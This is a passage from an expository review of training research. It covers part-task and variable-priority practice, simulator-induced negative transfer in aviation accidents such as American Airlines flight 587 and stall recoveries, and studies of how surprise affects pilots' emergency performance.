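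The ecological account could still be right that practice with movement works better. To test this, researchers would need to train two groups on the same clips, one answering aloud and one making the real movement, and compare them in matches. Injured players and teams traveling to a game often have to choose between video and no practice, so video can be worth using even if practice with movement would teach them more.

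## Practicing parts or simplified versions of a task

Part-task training is practice on components or simplified versions of a task before the whole task. For example, a cricketer who watches film of a bowler and calls out where the ball will go is practicing only part of batting. This training can save money, because a part may need only a simple device, and it may also speed up learning. A 1985 review by Wightman and Lintern divided it into three methods, and *Transfer between training of part-tasks in complex skill training* (Roessingh, Kappers and Koenderink, 2002) uses the same division. The surgical examples below are from keyhole surgery.

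| Method | What the trainee practices | In flying | In surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | One stage of the task | The last part of an approach to landing | Closing the incisions at the end of an operation |
| Fractionation | One of several things that people normally do at once | Controlling the airplane's pitch while an instructor controls its roll | Holding tissue taut with one hand while an instructor does the cutting |
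| Simplification | An easier version of the task | Flying a simulated airplane that responds to the stick with less delay than the real one | Stitching a dry foam pad that does not bleed or slip |

A single exercise can combine segmentation and fractionation. The cricketer's film uses segmentation because it stops before the ball's flight, and fractionation because it leaves out the footwork a batter does while watching the bowler.

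### How much the parts depend on each other

The best-known rule for choosing between part and whole practice comes from Naylor and Briggs (1963), in *Effects of task complexity and task organization on the relative efficiency*. It is based on how demanding each part of a task is by itself and how much the parts depend on each other. As the parts become more demanding, whole practice gains an advantage if they are closely linked, and part practice gains one if they are nearly independent. This is probably because someone who practices a linked part alone never meets the problems that the other parts create, whereas a learner can concentrate on one independent part at a time and miss little.

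Naylor and Briggs tested the rule with eight groups, who learned to predict events in a sequence. The groups differed in whether the task was simple or complex, whether its dimensions were independent or linked, and whether they practiced the whole task or a growing set of its parts. The results fit the rule. Predicting a sequence is very different from flying, but Wightman (1983) reached a similar conclusion about control tasks in *Part-Task Training Strategies in Simulated Carrier Landing Final Approach Training*. Wightman reported that in earlier experiments, fractionation had worked less well than whole practice when a task was complex and its parts were interdependent.

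The rule can be applied to a light airplane's approach to landing:

| Part | Difficulty alone | Dependence on other parts | Suggested practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the radio | Low | Low | Either method |
| Entering a route in the navigation computer | High | Low | Alone first |
| Lowering the flaps, wing panels that add lift and drag | Low | High | In flight, though the lever itself is easy to learn |
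| Controlling speed and descent | High | High | Both together |

A student pilot who is too low and raises the nose will also slow down. Adding power to recover the speed then changes the descent again. If an instructor controlled the descent while the student practiced controlling speed, the student would not learn how the two affect each other. The navigation computer works the same way whatever the airplane is doing, so the student can learn to use it at a desk.

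However, entering a new route into the computer during the descent competes with flying the airplane for the pilot's attention, even though the two tasks are mechanically independent. Practice at a desk does not teach a pilot to do both at once.

### Parts in sequence and parts at the same time

A 2013 meta-analysis by Wickens and others suggests that this ability to share attention matters a great deal. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014) reports the meta-analysis's results using two measures. The transfer ratio is the trained group's performance on the later test divided by the control group's, so a ratio of 0.87 means the trained group did 13% worse. Hedges' g is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, like Cohen's d but adjusted for small samples.

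| Type of training | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Part-task training overall | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Parts that people do in sequence in the full task | No clear cost or benefit | No clear cost or benefit |
| Parts that people do at the same time in the full task | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Whole task with changing priorities | 1.27 | +0.74 |

Segmentation therefore seems to do no harm on average, while fractionation does. A school might still choose segmentation to save money if the parts need only a cheap device. The figures are less precise than they look because the analysis treated 65 part-task comparisons from 22 studies as independent, even though comparisons from the same study share its trainees and flaws.

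Practicing a task in segments can also work better than practicing it whole. In Wightman's experiment, people learned to land on an aircraft carrier in a simulator. Some always flew the full approach, while others practiced it in segments, working backward from the ship. When both groups were tested on the full approach, those who had practiced in segments did better. Goettl and Shute (1996) describe practice of this kind, with approaches from 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 feet. Wightman points out that a pilot's margin for error shrinks toward the end of a landing, so short approaches concentrate practice where mistakes matter most. The test also took place in a simulator, so the advantage might not carry over to a real ship.

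McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013), in *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment*, studied a task whose parts compete mainly for attention. Trainees learned to drive a small robot vehicle by remote control while looking for and identifying other vehicles. Plott and colleagues report that trainees who had practiced only the parts in simulation did as well with a real robot a week later as those who had practiced the whole task. Fractionation did no detectable harm in this study, although it was harmful on average in the meta-analysis.

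Another group also practiced the parts in the live setting before its test, including three drives with the real robot that took 97 seconds on average. In the test, this group had fewer collisions and spent 46% less time on the robot than the other groups. Plott and colleagues argue that the extra training time does not fully explain the benefit. But no group had extra whole-task practice with the real robot before the test, so the advantage may have come from early experience with the robot rather than from dividing the task into parts.

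### Keeping the whole task but changing priorities

Variable-priority training has the best results in the table. In this method, people always do the whole task but concentrate on different parts of it in turn. Much of the research on it uses Space Fortress, a video game that researchers designed to study how people learn complex skills.

The player steers a spaceship with a joystick and shoots at a fortress in the middle of the screen, which shoots back. The ship has no brakes or friction, so it drifts until the player turns it and fires the engine. Destroying the fortress takes ten spaced hits and then a quick double shot. Mines chase the ship, and the player must remember three letters to tell one type of mine from another. The player must also watch a stream of symbols for two dollar signs in a row, which offer a bonus. According to *Parietal plasticity after training with a complex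 video game*, the game gives separate scores for destroying the fortress, keeping to a safe speed, staying inside a set area and dealing with mines.

In variable-priority training, an instructor might ask the player to focus on steering for several games and then on mines, while still playing the full game. Boot, Basak and colleagues (2010) found in *Transfer of skill engendered by complex task training* that people trained this way learned the game faster and mastered it better than people who always played for the highest total score.

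Lee, Boot and colleagues (2012), in *Performance gains from directed training do not transfer to untrained tasks*, gave people 30 hours of training and also found an advantage. It was still there seven months later and was largest for people who had started out badly. But their program was a hybrid. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy* describes a hybrid program in which the first five of 15 sessions also included separate practice on parts of the game. Changing priorities may therefore not explain all of the gains.

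Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, gave two groups of Israeli Air Force flight cadets ten hours of training in a complex computer game. One group practiced the specific skills of the game, and the other practiced managing attention under a heavy load. Both groups then did significantly better on test flights than a matched group that had not played, and the air force added the game to its regular training.

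The game looked nothing like a cockpit, so this is an unusually strong case of transfer without physical fidelity. Gopher and colleagues argued that the game and flying both require control of attention, which people can learn and apply elsewhere. However, the group trained on game skills also improved on the test flights, so special training in attention may not have been necessary. The cadets may also have flown better because ten hours of extra training made them more confident or motivated.

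Later studies found little of the broad transfer that this explanation predicts. Boot and colleagues tested people on tasks ranging from simple tests of memory and reasoning to complex simulations, and found transfer mostly to tasks that resembled the game. Lee and colleagues found that neither training method improved performance on untrained tasks, compared with a group that had played the game only a little.

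Neither study tested anyone in an aircraft, so the cadets' result could still be correct. But if the game had taught a general skill of managing attention, it should have helped with at least some of the other tasks. The cadets may have learned a narrower skill that both the game and flying require, such as controlling a moving vehicle while watching for several other things.

### When an easier version teaches the wrong strategy

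Suppose an instructor made Space Fortress easier by adding friction, so that the ship stopped whenever the player released the joystick. Players would learn to push briefly and let go. In the full game, this habit would send the ship drifting across the screen, because stopping requires turning around and firing the engine the other way. Sending fewer mines would be a safer way to simplify the game, because players could steer the same way in both versions. Researchers who practice on toy models, small AI systems simple enough to study fully, face a similar risk of learning habits that fail on the real task.

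In Wightman's experiment, simplified practice may have taught some trainees bad habits. For one group, the delay between moving the stick and seeing the airplane respond began short and grew to its normal length during training. This made no difference to trainees with good motor skills, but those with poor motor skills did worse on the final test than similar trainees who had practiced with the normal delay. With a short delay, a pilot can hold a correction until the error disappears, but with a longer one the airplane keeps responding after the pilot lets go, so the same habit makes it overshoot. Wightman suggests that the less skilled trainees could not break bad habits from earlier practice, but did not identify which habits they had.

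Instructors can raise the difficulty on a fixed schedule or adaptively, based on the learner's performance. Gray's successful baseball training was adaptive. In the meta-analysis, raising difficulty on a fixed schedule reduced transfer by 23%, and adaptive increases had a 36% advantage over fixed ones. A fixed schedule may move slow learners on too early and keep fast learners on easy material too long.

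These figures do not show that adaptive training is much better than practicing at full difficulty from the start. If the 23% loss is relative to full difficulty, the adaptive group would score only about 5% higher than the full-difficulty group (0.77 × 1.36 ≈ 1.05). Plott and colleagues say the evidence comparing adaptive with constant difficulty was less clear. Across both kinds of schedule, increasing difficulty helped on immediate tests (g = 0.46) but hurt on delayed ones (g = −0.36), so some of the apparent benefit may not last.

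Plott and colleagues then compared the methods directly. Trainees planned which unmanned vehicles to send to different areas, given each area's goals and the likely enemy activity. Those who worked on difficult scenarios throughout made better plans on one of the later tests than those whose scenarios had become harder on a fixed schedule. They also finished training in 14% less time than the fixed-schedule group and in less than half the time the adaptive groups took. The adaptive groups did not outperform the fixed-schedule group.

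A related experiment suggests how help could make trainees worse at planning. Trainees who had studied solved examples considered fewer factors and made worse choices than those who had not. Plott and colleagues suggest that the examples directed attention to certain factors, so trainees did not learn to look for others. Easy scenarios might have the same effect if trainees can solve them by considering only one or two factors.

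### When the whole task is too much

The main argument for starting with a part or simplified version of a task comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that people have limited mental capacity for performing a task and learning from it at the same time. If performing the task takes up a beginner's capacity, little is left for learning. Roessingh and colleagues write that a task can be so complex that practicing only the whole task prevents learning from starting.

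Wightman's results fit this. Trainees with good motor skills soon overcame the disadvantage of having practiced the whole approach, but those with poor motor skills did not. In the meta-analysis, part-task training also did less harm to novices (g = −0.25) than to experienced trainees (g = −0.93), though the transfer ratio was 0.84 for both. Part practice may also help people remember a skill. *Better Retention of Skill Operating a Simulated Hydraulic Excavator* (So, Proctor and colleagues, 2013) found that people retained a digging and loading task better after practicing its parts than after practicing the whole.

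Roessingh and colleagues built a mathematical model of how long to practice a part before moving to the whole. It measures skill as the number of times a person can complete the task in an hour. Suppose that:

- T is the total training time, and p is the time spent on the part.
- a is how quickly skill on the whole task grows with practice if the person has not practiced the part.
- b is how much each hour on the part adds to that speed of learning.
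- c is any immediate head start from part practice, which the model treats as constant.

Skill at the end of training is then:

c + (a + b × p) × (T − p)

More part practice makes later learning faster but leaves less time for it. The formula reaches its maximum when:

p = ½ × (T − a/b)

The ratio a/b is the number of hours of part practice that would double the speed of learning the whole task. If T is 16 hours and a/b is 4, the best plan is six hours on the part and ten on the whole. Leaving aside the head start, final skill would be 56% higher than after 16 hours on the whole task. If doubling the speed took 16 hours or more, the best plan under the formula would be to practice only the whole task. When a and b are positive, part practice should take less than half the total time.

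The model assumes that skill grows at a steady rate, although learning usually slows down. It is also based on an experiment with only 12 students. Six practiced only the full Space Fortress game. The other six began with a version that had no mines, which two played for about 100 minutes, two for about 200 and two for about 600. With two students at each length, differences in ability could easily distort the estimate of b.

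Part practice probably also helps some learners more than others. A person who can already cope with the whole task has less to gain from practicing a part of it. An instructor could let each student try the whole task briefly and use part practice only for those who cannot keep up.

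## When simulator training teaches the wrong response

Among Wightman's less skilled trainees, those who had simplified practice did worse than those who had normal practice. This result alone does not show negative transfer, because it does not compare simplified practice with no practice.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, makes the same comparison when it defines "negative training" in its *Safety Recommendation* (2004). The FAA's definition, which Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* quotes, covers training that unintentionally introduces incorrect information or invalid concepts and so could reduce safety. A course that teaches one false lesson but does more good than harm could meet the FAA's definition but not the NTSB's.

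Three other explanations can resemble negative transfer after an accident, and each needs different evidence.

| Diagnosis | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative transfer | Practice made performance worse | Trained people do worse than comparable untrained people |
| No transfer | Practice made no difference to the real task | Both groups perform about equally, in a study large enough to detect a difference |
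| Forgetting | People learned the skill, then lost it | The same people succeed soon after training and fail later |
| Sound training badly applied | Someone used a correct lesson in the wrong situation, or too forcefully | Records show that instructors taught the lesson's limits, and most other graduates respect them |

An accident investigator has only one crew to study, so cannot know how that crew would have flown without the training. The investigator can check whether the fatal action matches something the pilot had practiced. A match suggests that the training contributed, but untrained pilots may make the same mistake.

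### American Airlines flight 587

On November 12, 2001, an Airbus A300-600 took off from New York behind a Boeing 747, with the first officer flying. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the airplane met the 747's wake for the second time less than a minute and a half after liftoff. The first officer turned the control wheel sharply right and pushed the right rudder pedal, then pushed the pedals back and forth to their limits. Six and a half seconds after the first push, the tail fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

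The rudder, a hinged panel on the fin, swings an airplane's nose sideways. The airplane then moves partly sideways through the air (sideslip), which makes it roll. Because the roll lags behind the pedal, a pilot who tries to level the wings with the rudder can easily overcorrect. On flight 587 the reversals increased the sideslip from about 4 degrees to more than 11, and the load on the fin reached about twice the maximum its designers expected in service. The wake alone would have rolled the airplane only about 10 degrees further. If the first officer had stopped pushing the pedals at any time before the fin broke, the airplane would have steadied itself.

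American began developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996, after a review found that loss of control was the leading cause of accidents in large airliners. The first officer took the classroom course in March 1997 and the simulator sessions four times between then and the end of 2000. His course booklet described the rudder as the most effective way to control roll at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. A video of the course also warned pilots to use the rudder smoothly and in small amounts.

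In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake. The simulator rolled the airplane about 10 degrees one way, then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, the airline had programmed the simulator to ignore the wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Pilots did not know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly. In reports of real wake encounters by airliners of this size, pilots usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60.

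The simulator could not reproduce the sideways forces of a hard rudder input, and its pedals could move well past the correct limit for the airplane's speed. On the A300-600, the pedals travel less as speed rises, so at 240 knots a full rudder input takes only about 30% of the pedal movement it takes on the ground. A pilot used to the simulator could therefore command full rudder in the real airplane while believing he had used only part of it.

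After the crash, six pilots on the investigation's human performance team flew the exercise with four combinations of wheel and rudder, from partial wheel and no rudder to full use of both. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every combination. A pilot could therefore use full rudder in the exercise without seeing that it was unnecessary or feeling that it was dangerous.

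The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the separation of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It found that the design of the rudder system and elements of the training program contributed to those inputs. The staff's draft had listed the training first, but the Board reversed the order, with two of its five members voting against the change. One of them, Carol Carmody, argued that investigators had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before he took the course, and that the rudder system had not been an issue in some 16 million hours of testing and service. The NTSB concluded only that the exercise "could have caused" him to exaggerate the danger of wakes and develop the wrong control strategies.

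Sobie's *Upset-recovery programme at the centre of investigation* describes how American and Airbus disagreed about the training at a public hearing in 2002. American maintained that its instructors would not have taught such excessive inputs and that the program had saved lives. Its pilots' union countered that the crew had flown as they were trained to. Airbus drew attention to the course, and in 1997 it had joined Boeing and the FAA in a letter that called the program excellent but criticized its "excessive emphasis" on using the rudder to control roll. American had replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first or by itself, but one of its senior managers had warned that year that the simulator sessions were very likely to give pilots false confidence. Airbus, however, had not issued an official advisory about rudder use.

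The evidence that the exercise was misleading is strong, because investigators could fly it and measure it. The best evidence that the course affected the first officer comes from a captain who had flown with him in 1997. The captain recalled that the first officer had responded to a minor wake with rapid, alternating, full rudder inputs and had insisted that the course taught him to do so. This connects his habit to the course but not necessarily to the simulator, because the flight may have come before his first simulator session in November 1997.

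In 1997, another American Airlines crew overloaded the fin of an A300 by using the rudder heavily during a stall recovery. That suggests a problem with the course or the airplane's rudder system, not just with one pilot. The course probably made the first officer's reaction more likely. But he also tended to overreact to wakes in other ways, and nobody can establish how he would have flown without the course.

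### Recovering from a stall without losing height

For years, airlines also rewarded a response that can be fatal in a full stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack is so high that the airflow separates from it, and it loses much of its lift. To restore the flow, the pilot has to lower the nose, and the aircraft usually loses height as a result.

Older simulators could not reproduce a full stall, so airline pilots practiced "approaches to stall" instead. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator who wrote the Aviation Week column, recalls that pilots had to recover from the stall warning without losing altitude, by adding power and carefully controlling pitch. This can work at the first warning because the wing is still producing lift and the engines can speed the airplane up. In a full stall, trying to hold altitude keeps the nose high and the wing stalled. Osgood's surface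 predicts interference here because the cue is much the same but the right response is different.

The exercise was also predictable. A critic quoted in the FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* called it a scripted maneuver that pilots flew precisely to prepare for a test. He considered the emphasis on altitude unrealistic because most accidents and incidents happen high enough for a safe recovery.

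In December 1996, an Airborne Express crew deliberately stalled a DC-8 on a test flight over Virginia. According to Cox, both pilots left the nose high while the engines malfunctioned and the airplane fell. All six people aboard died. A senior manager had insisted that the company's pilots recover from stalls with power rather than pitch, and the company's old simulator had allowed this mistake to persist. Cox, whose background was similar to the captain's, was sure that the captain had once known the proper technique. If so, the company's training had overridden that knowledge. But the manager's instruction may have mattered more than the simulator.

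In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled near Buffalo and crashed after its captain repeatedly pulled back on the controls. Cox points out that pulling back fits the goal of holding altitude. The Buffalo crash is weaker evidence of negative transfer than the DC-8 crash, because a startled pilot might pull back regardless of training.

The NTSB then called for more realistic simulators and for practice with full, unexpected stalls, including ones in which the autopilot disconnects. The FAA issued new guidance in 2012 and changed the training rules for airlines in 2013. Pilots now practice stalls that go beyond the first warning, and reducing the angle of attack takes priority over limiting altitude loss. Old habits can persist, however. The Flight Safety Foundation describes Airbus stall trials with four experienced training pilots, the most experienced of whom was at first reluctant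 to lower the nose before adding thrust.

Cox credits the reforms with ending stall accidents at American airlines. He counts four accidents in large jets and 16 in turboprops between 1996 and 2008, and none since 2009 in which an airline pilot mismanaged a stall. The change is encouraging, but it began three years before the new guidance, so the accident record can't show that the reforms caused it. Airlines may have changed their teaching early, or pilots may have become more alert to stalls after the Buffalo crash.

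### Upsets in a real airplane

Controlled experiments can include an untrained group for comparison, which accident investigations lack. Before 2009, few such experiments had tested upset training, and some had found no benefit. In one, five groups of airline pilots with different amounts of upset training or aerobatic experience performed about equally in a modified Learjet.

Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*, gave student pilots ten hours in a classroom and ten hours of practice with Microsoft Flight Simulator on desktop computers. A control group had neither. Each pilot then flew in a real airplane with a safety pilot, closed their eyes while the safety pilot put the airplane into an upset, then opened them and tried to recover. The four upsets were nose-high upright, nose-low upright, nose-high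 inverted and nose-low inverted.

In the first phase, 28 trained pilots outperformed 30 untrained pilots on six of nine measures in at least one upset. For example, they applied power sooner and controlled the forces on the airplane better. But they did not do significantly better on altitude loss, the most important measure, and on average they lost slightly more altitude than the untrained pilots in three of the four upsets.

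Rogers and colleagues thought their own teaching was partly responsible. They had taught pilots to level the wings before pulling out of a dive, but pilots who roll too slowly lose less height if they do both at once. They had also taught a standard recovery for nose-high upsets that was not the best one for a powerful aerobatic airplane. Most of the pilots, trained or not, also moved the controls too little. If this explanation is right, the course taught both useful skills and some techniques that increased altitude loss, and the two roughly canceled out in the results.

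In the second phase, Rogers and colleagues revised the course and tested 25 newly trained pilots and 26 controls in a different airplane. The trained pilots now lost less altitude than the controls in every upset, but the difference was statistically significant only in the nose-low upsets.

| Upset | Trained pilots: feet lost | Untrained pilots: feet lost | Best result in safety-pilot training |
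|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 565 | 728 | 220 lost |
| Nose low, inverted | 949 | 1,069 | 350 lost |
| Nose high, upright | 331 | 340 | 50 gained |
| Nose high, inverted | 382 | 465 | 30 gained |

The improvement is consistent with the first course having contained mistakes, but does not prove that it did, because the airplane and the pilots also changed. The trained group averaged 201 flight hours, compared with 161 for the controls, so experience may explain some of its advantage. Because the controls had neither the software nor classroom teaching, the experiment cannot show how much the software contributed.

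The software may have limited what pilots learned about nose-high upsets, which often led to stalls at low speed. In the real airplane, a pilot can recover from one kind of stall by slightly relaxing the pull on the stick, but in the software the pilot had to stop pulling almost completely for a second or two. Rogers and colleagues thought this difference created a significant risk of negative training. The trained pilots still did no worse than the controls in nose-high upsets, so any harm did not outweigh the course's benefits.

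A follow-up study, *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training* (Leland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009), tested whether a much more elaborate simulator would do better. Twenty-five students took the same classroom course, then spent five hours on the desktop software and five in a centrifuge, a simulator on a spinning arm that can press pilots into their seats as a real pullout does. The students then faced the same upsets as the second-phase groups, in the same type of airplane.

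Both trained groups did significantly better than the controls, with a smaller difference between the two. The centrifuge group lost less altitude than the desktop group in three of the four upsets, but the advantage was not statistically significant (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). Two of the four researchers worked for the centrifuge's manufacturer, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits. However, with about 25 pilots per group, the study could have missed a modest advantage.

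### Practicing past the alarm

The new stall rules created a dilemma. Pilots should react to the first sign of a stall, but they can practice recovering from a full stall only if someone lets the stall develop after the warnings begin. Some instructors feared that pilots who let it develop themselves would learn to ignore alarms.

TNO, a Dutch research organization, tested this with 40 airline pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023). Half the pilots closed the throttle and let a simulated airliner slow down until it reached a set stage, which in most exercises meant flying past earlier warnings. The other half began each exercise with the simulator paused at that stage and recovered as soon as it restarted. Later, a sudden gust stalled the airplane while each pilot was busy with another task.

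The pilots who had flown past alarms began to lower the nose after 2.36 seconds on average, compared with 2.49 seconds for the others. The difference was not significant, and the spread of the results suggests that flying past alarms probably delayed the response by no more than about 0.2 seconds, if at all. These pilots also did better on a test of recognizing stalls, though not quite significantly. But they reported more time pressure and lowered the nose less forcefully. The gentler response is hard to interpret, because a forceful push can restore the airflow sooner but can also be a sign of startle.

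Landman and colleagues conclude that experiencing how a stall develops is good for pilots. The results count against the fear of delayed reactions, at least after one short session. But every pilot took the test in the training simulator immediately after practicing. There was no untrained group, so the experiment could show which of the two methods was better but not whether either had made pilots worse.

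In a second TNO experiment, instructors overruled pilots who wanted to respond to alarms. *Negative Transfer of Training* (2023) reports that this had no significant effect on how the pilots later handled the same kinds of events, although 32% said they had been confused during the test. The report treats the confusion as an indication of negative transfer. Confusion is a good reason to be careful with such exercises, but without worse performance it does not show negative transfer.

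### Why controlled studies rarely isolate the harm

Controlled studies rarely demonstrate negative transfer, although accidents provide vivid examples of it. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, found only about a dozen relevant recent studies, most of them in laboratory settings far from professional training. Serious negative transfer may be uncommon, or experiments may be poorly suited to finding it. Researchers cannot safely teach pilots a response they believe to be deadly and then test it in an airliner, and a mistake that occurs once in thousands of flights will probably not appear in a study of 40 pilots.

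An overall score can also hide interference on one action, as Baek and Papaj's experiment with bees suggested. The old stall exercise probably taught pilots two useful skills, noticing a warning and adding power promptly. A test that averaged their reaction time, use of power and control of the nose might have shown a benefit even if they were holding the nose too high. An examiner would have to score control of the nose separately, in a full stall, to find the error.

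### Keeping false lessons out of simulators

A simulator's aerodynamic model consists of the equations and data tables that determine how the simulated airplane responds. It is reliable only for the speeds, angles of attack and amounts of sideslip that its data cover. Outside that range, the computer has to extrapolate, so a technique that works in the simulator might fail in the air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA stresses that instructors should not use a simulator for upset training if it responds differently from the airplane. Instructors need to know where the simulator's data end and keep each exercise within those limits.

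This limit alone would not have fixed American's exercise. The airline said that its maneuvers had stayed within the range of valid data, which may well be true. The main false lessons came from two things the airline had added to the simulator's model, the disabled controls and the story about the heavy jet. After the crash, American removed the story. Instructors now placed the airplane in an unusual position, froze the simulator to discuss it, and then let the pilot recover.

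The NTSB also suggested that a motionless simulator or a simple computer display might be safer for teaching awareness of upsets, because it would be less likely to introduce incorrect information. Pilots would still need to practice recovery on something that responds correctly.

These safeguards depend on instructors who know where their simulators are inaccurate. Pennings and colleagues interviewed ten training experts, mostly from aviation, who worried about instructors who lacked this knowledge and courses too rushed to explain the differences. The experts also agreed that their organizations did not commonly measure the effects of training. Without such measurements, an airline might not discover that pilots had learned a wrong response until one of them used it in flight.

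## Training for surprise rather than for rehearsed emergencies

Pilots can know the right response to an emergency and still not use it when the emergency comes without warning. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on three standard emergencies in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as in training, but that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

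These pilots clearly knew the procedures. Geven argued that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognizing the many forms an emergency can take, much as Charney and Reder had suggested about training in general. The results show that predictable drills can overstate what pilots can do, but it is unclear how much of the trouble came from surprise, because the harder versions were unfamiliar as well as unexpected, and the experimenters did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

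### How startle differs from surprise

Startle is a reflexive stress response to a sudden stimulus, such as a loud bang. The body flinches within about a tenth of a second, the heart speeds up and attention turns to the possible threat. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Lightning can startle a pilot who knew storms were nearby, and a gauge that slowly drifts to an impossible reading can surprise a pilot without startling them.

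Surprise appears much more often than startle in incident reports. An American database received 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle between 1994 and 2013, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. The counts are rough because pilots often use the two words interchangeably.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) explain surprise in terms of "frames" in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*. A frame is a person's working explanation of a situation, along with the expectations and responses that go with it. Suppose the airspeed reading falls steadily during a climb. A pilot whose frame is "we are losing speed" will lower the nose or add power. If the instrument is faulty, that response disturbs an airplane that was flying normally. The pilot has to compare the reading with the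 engine power, nose angle and rate of climb to find the mistake, then switch to the frame "the instrument is wrong".

Switching frames takes effort, and stress makes it harder by occupying working memory and drawing attention to the threat. Failing to make sense of the situation then adds to the stress. The danger comes after the initial flinch, when a highly stressed pilot has to work out what is happening. Landman, quoted by Montague, doubts that a flinch itself has ever caused a crash.

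Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six pilots each flew eight scenarios in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine airplane. Six scenarios included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or cargo sliding toward the tail. During each event the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Afterward they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

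Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle scale. Surprise had no detectable effect after the analysis allowed for startle and for differences between scenarios. The startle effect was small. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.2 seconds, less than the 0.26 seconds that the engine failure alone added compared with a normal takeoff. Lightning was the most startling event, but it slowed answers only briefly, probably because pilots did not have to do anything about it.

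The number task measured pilots' spare attention, not their understanding of the failure. According to the frame account, surprise does harm mainly by causing misunderstanding, so Chen's result is only weak evidence against that account.

### The same stall with and without a warning

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had to deceive pilots to surprise them in a simulator. They told 20 airline pilots that the session had one part on stalls and another on illusions of movement, but the second part was invented. After some practice at recovering from stalls, each pilot faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, in an order that varied between pilots.

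In one flight, the pilot knew a stall would come at a certain landmark. In the other, the pilot expected to climb and report any odd sensations. Just before the landmark, an experimenter asked for a rating on a sickness scale mounted low in the cockpit. While the pilot looked at the scale, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it, announced stall (of 20) | Pilots who did it, surprise stall (of 20) |
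|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Lower the nose enough, and avoid a second stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 | 3 |

No pilot completed more steps in the surprise stall than in the announced one, and 14 completed fewer. One pilot said afterward that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch", which fits the frame account well.

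The practical harm was modest. Every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of height, and the average loss rose only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. Looking away from the instruments probably explains some of the two-second delay before pilots reacted, but it is less likely to explain why ten fewer pilots began by lowering the nose. Many pilots missed steps even when they were warned, so they had not fully learned the procedure. A better-learned procedure might hold up better under surprise.

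### Practicing without knowing what will fail

In 2018 the same Dutch group tested whether less predictable practice prepares pilots better for surprise. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller airplane largely unfamiliar to them. Each made 14 short runs, about half an hour of flying in total. In six runs, an engine failed during takeoff. In the other eight, the pilot flew low over a runway with either a rudder failure or an engine failure.

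Ten pilots had predictable practice. They did all the runs of one kind together, mostly as exact repeats, and knew in advance what would fail and how to respond. The other ten switched to a different problem every two runs. Before the first run of each pair, they knew only that something would go wrong, and after it they learned what had gone wrong and how to handle it. The timing of the failure, the wind and the engine that failed also varied. This group generally took longer to name the fault during practice.

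The main test took place at a different simulated airport. The right engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Pilots then had to land, which they had not practiced with an engine out. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the airplane rolls and turns toward the weaker one. Below about 80 knots the controls cannot prevent this, and adding power on the good engine makes it worse. Pilots could solve the problem by landing at high speed, or by using little power and descending more steeply.

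| Result in the test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| How surprising the failures were (1–5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| How easy they were to understand (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Three pilots in the predictable group added power as they lost control. The two groups performed about equally on a separate test of basic handling, so the varied group does not seem to have simply become better at flying the airplane. The varied group's pilots were not reliably faster at naming the faults in the test, but they responded to them better.

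A difference of nine landings to two would very rarely arise by chance, but with ten pilots per group the typical size of the benefit is uncertain. Some of the benefit may also have come from seeing more versions of the problem rather than from having to diagnose them. The test required pilots to keep flying after a right-engine failure. The varied group had practiced this in four runs, but the predictable group never had, because all its right-engine failures came on takeoffs that the pilot was supposed to abandon. Everyone took the test soon after practice, in the same simulator, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a real airplane.

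### Why this kind of practice looks worse

The training combined three changes, and each takes away something that makes practice easier:

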